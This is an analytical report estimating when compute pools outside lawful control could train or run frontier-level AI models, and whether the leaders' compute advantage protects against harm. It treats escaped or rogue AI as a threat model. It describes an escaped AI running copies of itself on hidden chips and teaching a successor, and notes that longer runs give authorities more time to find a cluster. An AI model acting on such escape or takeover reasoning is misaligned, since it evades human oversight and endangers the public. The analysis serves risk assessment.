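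None of these projects shows what home computers can do. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which TAO Daily prices at $50 an hour, compared with $1.25 for one A100. Researchers came closest to a network of gaming machines in early 2026, when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each.

Training over the internet has grown quickly from a tiny base. Epoch AI found that the largest runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the rates will hold, because the projects would run out of willing participants before they ran out of technical improvements. The largest volunteer computing project, the protein-simulation network Folding@home,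 peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4.

Folding@home reached that size by asking the public for help during a pandemic. A rogue AI could hardly do the same, so the figure is more useful as a generous upper bound for a pool of scattered machines than as an estimate of its likely size. The volunteer projects are mostly sanctioned compute, since known companies run them in public and any owner can withdraw a machine.

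### Usable sizes for training and for running

At 40% of full speed, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in three months. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the training capacity of a pool with fast links throughout. For a scattered pool, this estimate assumes eight-chip servers connected only by the internet, so the pool of 1,000 chips has 125 servers and the pool of 10,000 has 1,250. If each eightfold increase in the number of servers reduces training capacity by a factor of 1.5, capacity falls by factors of 2.6 and 4 in the two pools. At INTELLECT-1's rate, the servers also lose 16% of the time waiting to exchange data.

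| Pool | Share of world stock | Copies of Kimi K3 | Three months' training, fast links | Three months' training, scattered servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming computer | 0.000002% | none | 10^21 FLOP | – |
| 1,000 H100s | 0.005% | about 800 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | worth 10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 H100s | 0.05% | about 8,000 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | worth 6 × 10^24 FLOP |

Grok 4's training used 16 times the compute that 10,000 chips with fast links could supply, and 160 times what 1,000 could. For scattered servers, the multiples are about 80 and 500. These last-column estimates are the least certain, because they rely on the extrapolation from eight sites. The estimate for 10,000 scattered chips is about 13 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Readers who prefer to count only what has already been done can use Covenant-72B's 5 × 10^23 FLOP for both scattered pools.

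The copy counts assume that the H100s are in groups of 24, with fast links inside each group, and that each group runs about 20 copies at once. A lone server of eight H100s is too small for Kimi K3 and would have to run a model with fewer than about a trillion parameters. The gaming computer can run only a much smaller model, with around 35 billion parameters.

H100 equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but running a model depends more on memory. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, mainly because newer chips are better suited to running them. A pool of 10,000 actual H100s is therefore losing its share of that capacity faster than its share of raw computing power. A pool of the newest chips with the same H100-equivalent rating could run considerably more copies of a model than the table shows.

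## Calculating when outside compute reaches today's frontier

A pool of 10,000 H100s cannot match Grok 4's training compute in three months, but better methods reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model each year. Four numbers determine when the pool will be large enough. R is the compute needed to train a frontier model today, and P is the compute the pool can deliver in one training run. Each year, the requirement falls by a factor of g and the pool grows by a factor of h.

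### The crossing formula

After t years, the requirement has fallen to R/g^t and the pool can deliver P × h^t. The crossing comes when the two are equal:

R / g^t = P × h^t

Rearranging gives R/P = (g × h)^t, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(R/P) / ln(g × h)

If P is already larger than R, t is negative, which means that the crossing has already happened.

Suppose the pool has 10,000 H100s and runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 35% of full speed, slightly below the 40% assumed earlier, the pool delivers

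P = 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so R/P is about 18.5 and its natural logarithm is 2.92. If the pool stays the same size (h = 1) and g is 10, the run can start after 2.92/2.30 years, or about 15 months. The model would be ready three months later.

### What today's best models took to train

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so it is a poor guide to the frontier at the end of 2026. If frontier training compute had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, R would now be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

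Grok 4 also used more compute than its capability required. GPT-5 used about a fifth as much, yet it scores higher on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with 150 to Grok 4's 147.

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest a much lower R. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. These models include some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread, the figure covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

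"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the thread, thinks the strongest models may have used more. He guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5 and estimates that methods developed since then cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. On his figures, training a model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP today, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more.

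Ritchie notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) that indirect estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate. The table therefore gives the wait for two values of R, the lower from Anthropic's statement and the higher from Grok 4.

| Pool | R (FLOP) | g = 2.23 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 50 |
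|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10^26 | 1.6 years | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 H100s | 5 × 10^26 | 3.6 years | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 H100s | 10^26 | 4.5 years | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 H100s | 5 × 10^26 | 6.5 years | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

All the figures assume a pool of fixed size with fast links throughout. The column for 10 applies to a skilled group that can learn from each new generation of strong models, and the column for 3 applies to a group with only public methods. For 10,000 chips, the wait before the run can start is then seven months to 2.7 years.

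These dates are for matching released models. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026 on the company's own version of the ECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, so matching it may require a larger R.

### Which input matters most

The baseline for the next table is a pool of 10,000 H100s that does not grow, with an R of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a g of 10. The wait is then 1.3 years. Each row changes one input.

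| Input | From | To | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the requirement (g) | 3 | 50 | 2.7 to 0.7 |
| Chips in the pool | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.3 to 0.3 |
| Frontier training compute (R) | 5 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 2.3 to 0.6 |
| Yearly growth of the pool (h) | 1 | 3.3 | 1.3 to 0.8 |
| Share of full speed | 20% | 50% | 1.5 to 1.1 |

The rate of decline, g, matters most because it also determines how far an error in R or P moves the date. A tenfold error in either moves it by 2.1 years when g is 3, one year when g is 10 and seven months when g is 50. Uncertainty about g changes the wait by about as much as a hundredfold difference in the size of the pool.

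But g matters less as R and P get closer. With R at 10^26, about 37,000 H100s could do the run in 90 days using today's methods, so g would not affect the date. The chips smuggled into China, perhaps 75,000 H100s' worth, could do it in about 45 days if somebody gathered them in one place, though most are probably within the Chinese government's reach.

How fast the pool grows depends on who owns it. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. For an owner with a fixed budget who delays buying the chips, h is therefore about 1.5, which shortens the wait from 15 months to 13. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the pool kept a constant share of that capacity, the wait would be ten months. If g is only 3, 3.3-fold growth cuts the wait from 2.7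 years to 1.3, so controls on buying chips matter more when algorithmic progress is slow.

The owner could also start earlier and let the run last longer. The run finishes earliest if it lasts 1/ln(g) years, which is about five months if g is 10 and eleven months if g is 3. With R at 5 × 10^26, the longer run finishes less than a month sooner if g is 10, but about six months sooner if g is 3. However, running a large cluster for eleven months gives the authorities more time to find it.

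All these calculations treat g as constant, although AI systems now do part of the research that determines it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation that Anthropic has probably already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as overall capability progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. If the yearly fall in required compute also doubled on a logarithmic scale, for example from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100, every wait in the first table would halve. Outsiders would benefit from this speedup only as the new methods reached them.

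### What the formula leaves out

Reinforcement learning can make models with nearly identical pre-training differ greatly in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that a model's prediction error after pre-training does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same prediction error, 机器之心 reports, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about a year and a half of progress. An outsider who had enough compute only for the pre-training would end up with a model closer to GPT-4o.

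McCandlish's figure includes the compute for reinforcement learning but not the work of preparing for it. Developers have to build or obtain training environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring the results. Anthropic uses thousands of them, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing the tasks well. Developers also have to produce or obtain good training text.

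Experiments and failed runs also take compute, but Epoch AI counts only the final run as "training compute". It puts OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. In December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The pool of 10,000 H100s would need more than two months for one such run.

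Anyone copying a known method can skip many of these experiments, but probably not all. The simplest correction is to multiply R by the ratio of the project's total compute to the compute of its final run. If the whole project takes three times as much compute as its final run, the wait grows by about six months when g is 10 and by a year when g is 3.

Poor links between chips reduce P. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 H100s scattered in eight-chip servers do about a fifth of the work of a single cluster, which adds roughly eight months to the wait if g is 10 and 17 months if g is 3. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would shorten the wait, since an H100 can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast. If that doubled P, it would save nearly four months if g is 10.

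Skilled labour has no obvious equivalent in FLOP. A rogue AI might do much of the research and engineering itself, but the chips running its copies can't be used for training at the same time. If half the pool runs copies, P halves, and the wait grows by nearly four months at a g of 10. Most of the omissions make the real date later than the one in the table, so the table is a better guide to when there is enough compute for a run than to when somebody will succeed at it.

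### A test on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

OpenAI released GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, according to Josephson. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. A cluster of 10,000 H800s could have finished the run in about 12 days, and a cluster of 1,000 in less than four months.

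At 35% of full speed, those hours come to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives nearly the same answer. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek therefore used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute 21 months later, which implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. This estimate is probably too low, because DeepSeek-V3 was clearly the better model, especially at mathematics and programming. If reaching its level with GPT-4's methods would have taken three times GPT-4's compute, the factor rises to nearly 5. Another developer may also have matched GPT-4 earlier with equally little compute, which would raise the factor too.

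A forecaster in March 2023 could have used the formula to estimate when 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to match GPT-4. With a g of 3, the formula gives 19 months, or October 2024, two months before DeepSeek-V3 came out. With a g of 10, it gives December 2023. That would have been wrong, because no rival overtook GPT-4 on the ECI for about a year, however much compute it used.

The test supports the formula with a rate of 3 to 5 for that period, but it does not rule out a rate of 10 today. In 2023, GPT-4's rivals had few strong models to learn from, and the methods behind reasoning models were not yet public. Followers now match new capabilities within months.

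A single pair of models is also weak evidence of how fast compute requirements fall. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took 30.84 million H100 hours, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed five months later. That drop works out to nearly 300-fold a year, but it is so large because Meta used far more compute than an efficient developer needed.

DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research, trial runs, salaries, data and the later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, although it became famous as the price of a frontier model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats V3 and R1 as one model because they share one large training run. Someone who had the chips for those 12 days but lacked DeepSeek's researchers and previous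 experiments could not have expected the same result.

### When outsiders can run an equally capable model

The same formula works for running a model if R is the smallest number of chips that can run it and P is the number in the pool. Kimi K3 needs about 24 H100s, and a model of Mythos Preview's rumoured size would need at least 63. For pools of 1,000 and 10,000 chips, the logarithm of R/P is therefore negative, which means both pools are already large enough to run either model.

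Such a pool lacks only the model's weights. An escaped AI brings its own copy, but outsiders who cannot steal the weights have to wait 4 to 12 months for someone to publish an equivalent model.

Outside compute can reach a particular dangerous skill sooner than it reaches the frontier as a whole. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The cost of such work is likely to fall quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slow end, a $1,000 attack would cost about $110 a year later.

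The largest model a gaming computer can hold is 250 times smaller than Mythos Preview, which is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. If the size needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, closing that gap would take 2.4 years. On benchmarks, models that fit on a gaming computer lag the frontier by only about a year, so the 2.4-year estimate is a better guide for broad, lengthy work than for narrow skills.

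### Reading the two dates together

An outsider gains the capability by obtaining published weights or by training an equivalent model, whichever happens first. An outsider with 10,000 H100s connected by fast links is likely to have access to published weights within 4 to 12 months. Training an equivalent on that pool takes 10 to 18 months at a g of 10, including the 90-day run, and up to 35 months at a g of 3. As long as developers keep publishing strong models, most outsiders with such a pool have little reason to train their own.

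If developers stop publishing weights and prevent their theft, the training date limits how long secrecy can work, because after that date the pool is large enough to train an equivalent model without anyone else's weights. Secrecy might delay a well-equipped outsider by only a few months if R is 10^26 and g is 10, but it could gain about two years if R is 5 × 10^26 and g is 3.

For an AI that has escaped with its own weights, the training date is roughly when it could start building an equally capable successor from scratch. It could start sooner by acting as the successor's teacher. If that cut the compute needed by a factor of 4 and public methods improved threefold a year, 10,000 H100s could start the run after about 17 months instead of 32, with R at 5 × 10^26. Until then, it could run many copies of itself and use spare chips to train them further on particular tasks.

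## Tracking the leaders' advantage while requirements fall

If the training requirement falls tenfold a year, an outsider with 10,000 H100s might need about 18 months to match today's best model. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continued, the top score would rise by about 21 points in those 18 months, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150).

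### Cheaper capability helps both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained how a capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead. They treat a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Hardware (f_h) turns dollars into operations, and algorithms (f_a) turn operations into performance. Improvements in both have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, for the largest investor as well as the smallest. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone with $1,000 in 2021 could spend 200 times what that accuracy required and train a better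 classifier.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. The large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. The company can do so later, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor has a better model and may have discovered another dangerous capability that nobody else can yet reproduce.

The basic version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that better chips and methods reach everyone equally, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. The lead grows if large investors increase their spending faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods and methods that save more compute in larger runs also widen the lead.

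The lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute hardly improves them. The practical ceiling can be lower than the technical one. For example, an application that recognises a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from understanding rare words. Steeply diminishing returns also shrink the lead. The lead can also disappear suddenly if a developer releases its model's weights or someone steals them.

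A small lead can still be worth a lot in direct competition. For example, a trading program slightly faster than its rivals may take most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues also note that large investors whose models are near a performance ceiling can run more copies of them, or run them faster.

AI models still seem some way from the ceiling for broad professional work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees.

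### How fast the leaders are moving

Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year comes from a straight line fitted to the scores of 13 reasoning models, each of which had the highest score when it came out. They run from o1-mini (137) in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 (162) in June 2026. A line through ten models of the older, non-reasoning type, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by only 6 points a year. The date and size of the acceleration depend on the measure. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while progress on METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% in October 2024.

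Newer models have scored on or above the line. The line reaches about 166 in mid-September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the same that month, according to Epoch AI. The line reaches 168 in mid-November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the 90% range. That month, Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index, which may explain part of the difference.

Spending is growing quickly as well. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the large cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still could not meet demand. Part of this spending goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems,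 so spending growth overstates the growth in chips.

The computing power of newly sold AI chips is a better guide. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, 200 times the larger of the two hypothetical outside pools. The record for the biggest single data centre, which matters most for training, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

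Money could eventually slow this growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by five big cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow more or use their savings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's construction plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But with AI investment already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thinks that greatly accelerating chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Lawful compute will probably keep growing for the next year or two, though not much faster than it does now.

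### Four measures of the lead

People measure the leaders' advantage as a ratio of compute, a lead in months, a difference in capability or a ratio of running copies. These measures can move in opposite directions.

The simplest measure of the leaders' advantage is the ratio of compute. With about 38 million H100 equivalents in the world in December 2026, the ratio for a pool of 10,000 is 3,800 to 1. If the world total grows 2.5-fold over the next year and the pool does not grow, the ratio rises to 9,500 to 1. If smugglers instead divert a constant share of all new chips, the ratio stays the same.

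The ratio of copies should grow faster. If the world's capacity to run AI agents again grows 4.6-fold in a year, the lawful side could run 4.6 times as many copies as a year earlier for each copy running on a pool of old H100s. But lawful owners may prefer larger models, and a model that needs four times as much hardware per copy would use up most of that gain.

The lag in months depends on how fast the leader is moving as well as on the size of the gap. If the leader has r times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then the leader was at the follower's level

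lag = ln(r) / ln(G)

years ago. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 18.5 times what 10,000 H100s can deliver in 90 days. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, G is 50 and the lag is nine months. If methods improved 100-fold a year, G would be 500 and the lag would be less than six months, although the leader would still have 18.5 times as much compute. A shrinking lag can therefore mean that everyone is moving faster, without the follower having gained any ground.

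The nine-month lag measures how long ago the leader was at the level the pool can match now. It is shorter than the 15 months until the pool can start matching today's best model, because the leader advanced through both more compute and better methods, while a fixed pool can advance only through better methods.

For the same reason, a fixed pool of compute falls further behind each year. Its effective compute grows tenfold while the leader's grows 50-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the pool's growth is 59% of the leader's (ln 10 / ln 50). If index scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the leader gains 14 points a year and the pool gains about 8.

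| Measure | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| World's compute divided by the pool's | 3,800 | 9,500 |
| Frontier training run divided by the pool's | 18.5 | 93 |
| Lag of a model trained on the pool | 9 months | 14 months |
| Difference on the index | 10 points | 16 points |
| Lawful copies for each copy in the pool (2026 = 1) | 1 | 4.6 |

These are extrapolations from recent trends, and the lag is sensitive to the inputs. If a frontier run takes only 10^26 FLOP, the lag today is four months. If the outsider's methods improve threefold a year while the leaders' improve tenfold, the lag grows by nearly nine months a year instead of five. But the leaders have the advantage in all five rows, as long as the outsider has a fixed number of chips and trains its own model.

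Someone who downloads published weights does much better, because the companies that publish them are expanding too. By Epoch AI's count, these companies' average lag behind the leaders rose from three months to four. This is weak evidence that the lead is widening, because the first average covers nearly three years and the second only five months.

The gap in ability has probably grown more than the extra month suggests. When the frontier advanced by 6 points a year, a four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points, but at 14 points a year it means nearly 5. The measured gap was larger still, averaging 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), or about seven months of progress at the present pace.

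The gap also changes a lot within a year. On the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, the best open-weight model was about 7 points behind at the end of January, nearly 11 behind in late April and 5 behind after Kimi K3 came out in July. The lag AISI measured in hacking narrowed over roughly the same period that the general lag widened. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the frontier has just advanced sharply. Overall, the open-weight record suggests that the leaders keep their advantage, with no clear sign that it is growing or shrinking.

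### The argument that small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the leaders' advantage eventually fades even though they keep increasing their spending. In its argument, the avoidable part of a model's loss, or prediction error, falls in proportion to C^−α, where C is effective compute and α is a small positive number, so each tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before.

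Two developers start with $1,000 of training compute. Better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold) raise the effective compute of both by a factor a of 3.9 a year. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows by a factor b of 14. At first the leader pulls ahead. Later both models approach the same minimum loss, and the difference between them shrinks. It is largest

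t = ln(ln b / ln a) / (α ln(b/a))

years after the small budget was itself enough for a frontier model. With an α of 0.155, from the Chinchilla scaling law, the peak comes after a little over three years. With the older estimate of 0.057, it takes nine or ten. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, suggests that the biggest advantages of very large training budgets may already have arrived.

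The formula gives a less clear answer for an outside pool, because the date when the leader's advantage peaks depends heavily on the scaling exponent and on how fast methods improve. A pool of 10,000 H100s delivers roughly GPT-4's training compute in 90 days, so the calculation starts in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. It assumes that the pool's chips stay the same, so the pool gains only from better methods, while the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year. If methods improve tenfold a year, the difference in loss peaked in spring 2025 with the newer exponent, but peaks around the end of 2028 with the older one. If they improve 2.8-fold a year, the peak comes at the end of 2026 with the newer exponent and in 2033 with the older one.

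A simpler example holds the ratio of compute constant. Suppose the avoidable loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, and the leader has 1,000 times the follower's compute. If the follower's loss is 1.00, the leader's is 1,000^−0.05, or 0.71. If better methods and chips then multiply both sides' effective compute by 1,000, the follower's loss falls to 0.71 and the leader's to 0.50. The follower's loss is still 1.41 times the leader's, but the difference has fallen from 0.29 to 0.21. Halving the original difference would require a million-fold gain in effective compute for both sides, or six years at tenfold a year.

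Gundlach and colleagues expect much faster convergence for people who run models than for people who train them. They assume that a fixed budget can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. In their scaling law, a model ten times larger corresponds to 100 times the training compute. The user therefore catches up quickly until they can afford to run the best existing model, provided its developer makes it available to them.

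Their data only partly support the argument. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best came close to the overall leader on the MMLU-Pro exam. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, although parameter count is a rough proxy for training compute.

### What a small difference in loss means

The leader's advantage in loss may shrink while its advantage in useful ability does not. Gundlach and colleagues suggest judging a difference in loss by how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. If the losses in the example are in natural-logarithm units, the observer needs about 9 tokens at the start and 13 after the 1,000-fold gain, so the models become only slightly harder to tell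 apart.

Average text also contains few of the hardest problems. A model has to learn arithmetic to predict the small share of tokens that depend on it, so a tiny improvement in average loss can reflect a new skill. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning or to training on AI-generated data. That uncertainty is a serious limitation in 2026, because the frontier began advancing faster around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

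A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, showed that the conclusion depends on how performance is measured. It proved that results from small and large budgets always converge if the score has a maximum and more compute never lowers the score. On a test capped at 100%, for example, the leader gets close to 100% first and the follower eventually catches up. If the score has no maximum, the gap usually remains. It closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Scores that rise with the logarithm of compute, as the ECI roughly does, grow too fast for the gap to close.

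Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once a cheap model gets nearly every piece right, a better one is hardly worth paying for to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so they keep benefiting from better models.

Both engineers could be using the same models. If a model fails at each step of a task with a small probability ε, it can finish a task of about −ln(q)/ε steps with probability q. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete with the same probability. Suppose that in the worked example the error rate is proportional to the loss, and the follower's model completes 10-hour tasks half the time.

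| | Follower | Leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Loss after both gain 1,000-fold | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Task length at the start | 10 hours | 14 hours | 4 hours |
| Task length after both gain 1,000-fold | 14 hours | 20 hours | 6 hours |

The difference in loss shrinks while the difference in task length grows, although the models and their compute are the same in both comparisons.

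Actual task lengths have risen much faster than in this example. In the figures Fogelson and colleagues use, the length of task that the best models complete half the time doubles every seven months. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, while the leaders' effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. If effective compute explains all the growth in task length, a 1,000-fold advantage corresponds to tasks nearly 30 times as long. This estimate is probably too high, because new kinds of training and better tools for AI agents also contributed. Even so, a modest difference in loss can accompany a very large difference in what models can do on their own.

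Fogelson and colleagues also simulated a developer whose budget stays at GPT-4's level. Its models advance at 55% of the frontier's speed. The gap in task length keeps growing until the simulation ends in 2040, while the gap in success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours rises and then falls. The researchers call these results stylised estimates, not forecasts. In practice, the gap could take longer to close if the leading companies keep their best methods secret, and the leaders may pull further ahead before it starts to narrow.

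Chess programs already show both patterns. A cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so more computing power makes almost no difference to a program's results against humans. But the phone still loses to the strongest program on a large computer. Similarly, an outsider's model that is good enough for a fixed task stays good enough however far the frontier advances, but it may never catch up if it has to outperform the leaders' newest models.

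## Judging whether a larger share of compute still protects

The chess comparison suggests asking, for each kind of harm a rogue AI might cause, whether an attack would become less likely to succeed if the defenders' models improved for another year while the attacker's ability stayed the same. If so, the danger is relative. The attacker has to outdo the defender, so a lawful side with most of the compute has an advantage. Otherwise, the danger is fixed, meaning that the attacker only has to reach a certain level of ability, and what matters is when outside compute reaches that level.

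### Applying the test

Payment fraud is a relative danger. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. As the bank's model improves, a fraudster who keeps using the same methods will succeed less often. The bank can also survive some failures, since if it stops 99 attempts out of 100, it loses only one payment.

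A dangerous pathogen is close to the opposite case. A virus that is already spreading doesn't become less infectious because a company has trained a better model, and one release could be enough. Suppose 100 outside groups have the ability to release such a pathogen, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so. The chance of at least one release within a year is then 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, regardless of the size of the leaders' advantage.

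| Harm | What the attacker needs | Effect of the defenders' larger share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting new software flaws | To find them before defenders do | Large, if someone fixes what the defenders find |
| Attacking machines that nobody has updated | To be able to use a known flaw | Small until the owner updates |
| Payment fraud | To get past the bank's current checks | Large |
| Competing for legal income | To do better than rivals | Large |
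| Releasing a dangerous pathogen | To reach a fixed level of ability | Only through protection built beforehand |

The second row shows how a relative danger can become fixed for some victims. A hospital that runs ten-year-old software gains nothing from a better bug-finding model until someone updates its machines. Defenders can also raise a fixed level through physical changes, such as installing air filters. Better models can help design the filters, but people still have to install them. If every public building had good filters, an attacker would need a more infectious pathogen to cause the same harm.

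The date may also come earlier than the calculations for frontier models suggest. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that some specialised biological models could be dangerous without needing much training compute. A comparison with the compute used to train Grok 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 would understate the risk from these models.

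### Byrnes's argument that good AI may not be enough

Several years before his work on algorithmic progress, Steven Byrnes asked whether a powerful and well-behaved AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human-level abilities or better across most tasks) could protect the world from a bad one that somebody else builds later. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argued against relying on this protection because he thought it would fail in many cases.

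Defenders with more compute than attackers may still fail to stop them, partly because attack may be easier than defence. An attacker needs to find only one of the weak points a defender has to protect, and destroying something usually takes less effort than building it. People may also not trust a good AGI enough to let it act. Even if its developers are convinced that it is safe, they would still have to convince the governments, companies and voters whose networks and laboratories it would protect, and waiting for their permission would slow its response.

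A rogue AI also avoids limits that defenders accept. In a comment on Byrnes's series about brain-like AGI, Max Ra quotes a passage listing such advantages. The rogue can steal resources, manipulate people with lies and cause wars or blackouts, and it doesn't have to get people with different beliefs to agree on a plan. These advantages directly challenge the strategy-stealing assumption, because a defender that obeys the law cannot copy theft or blackmail.

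Byrnes doubted that better cyber security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remaining options were drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone else from building AGI, or using a friendly AGI that would act without accepting human correction. He expected responsible people to be reluctant to try them, and a mistake in doing so could be disastrous.

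How much of this applies to a rogue AI with little compute depends on the kind of danger. In a relative contest, all of Byrnes's reasons reduce what each lawful chip achieves. Against a pool of 10,000 chips, they would have to reduce it 3,800-fold to make the two sides equal, which seems unlikely if the lawful side uses its chips for defence. Against a fixed danger, no compute advantage is large enough by itself, and most of Byrnes's argument still applies. The argument also applies more strongly to a careless company with a large data centre than to a hidden pool.

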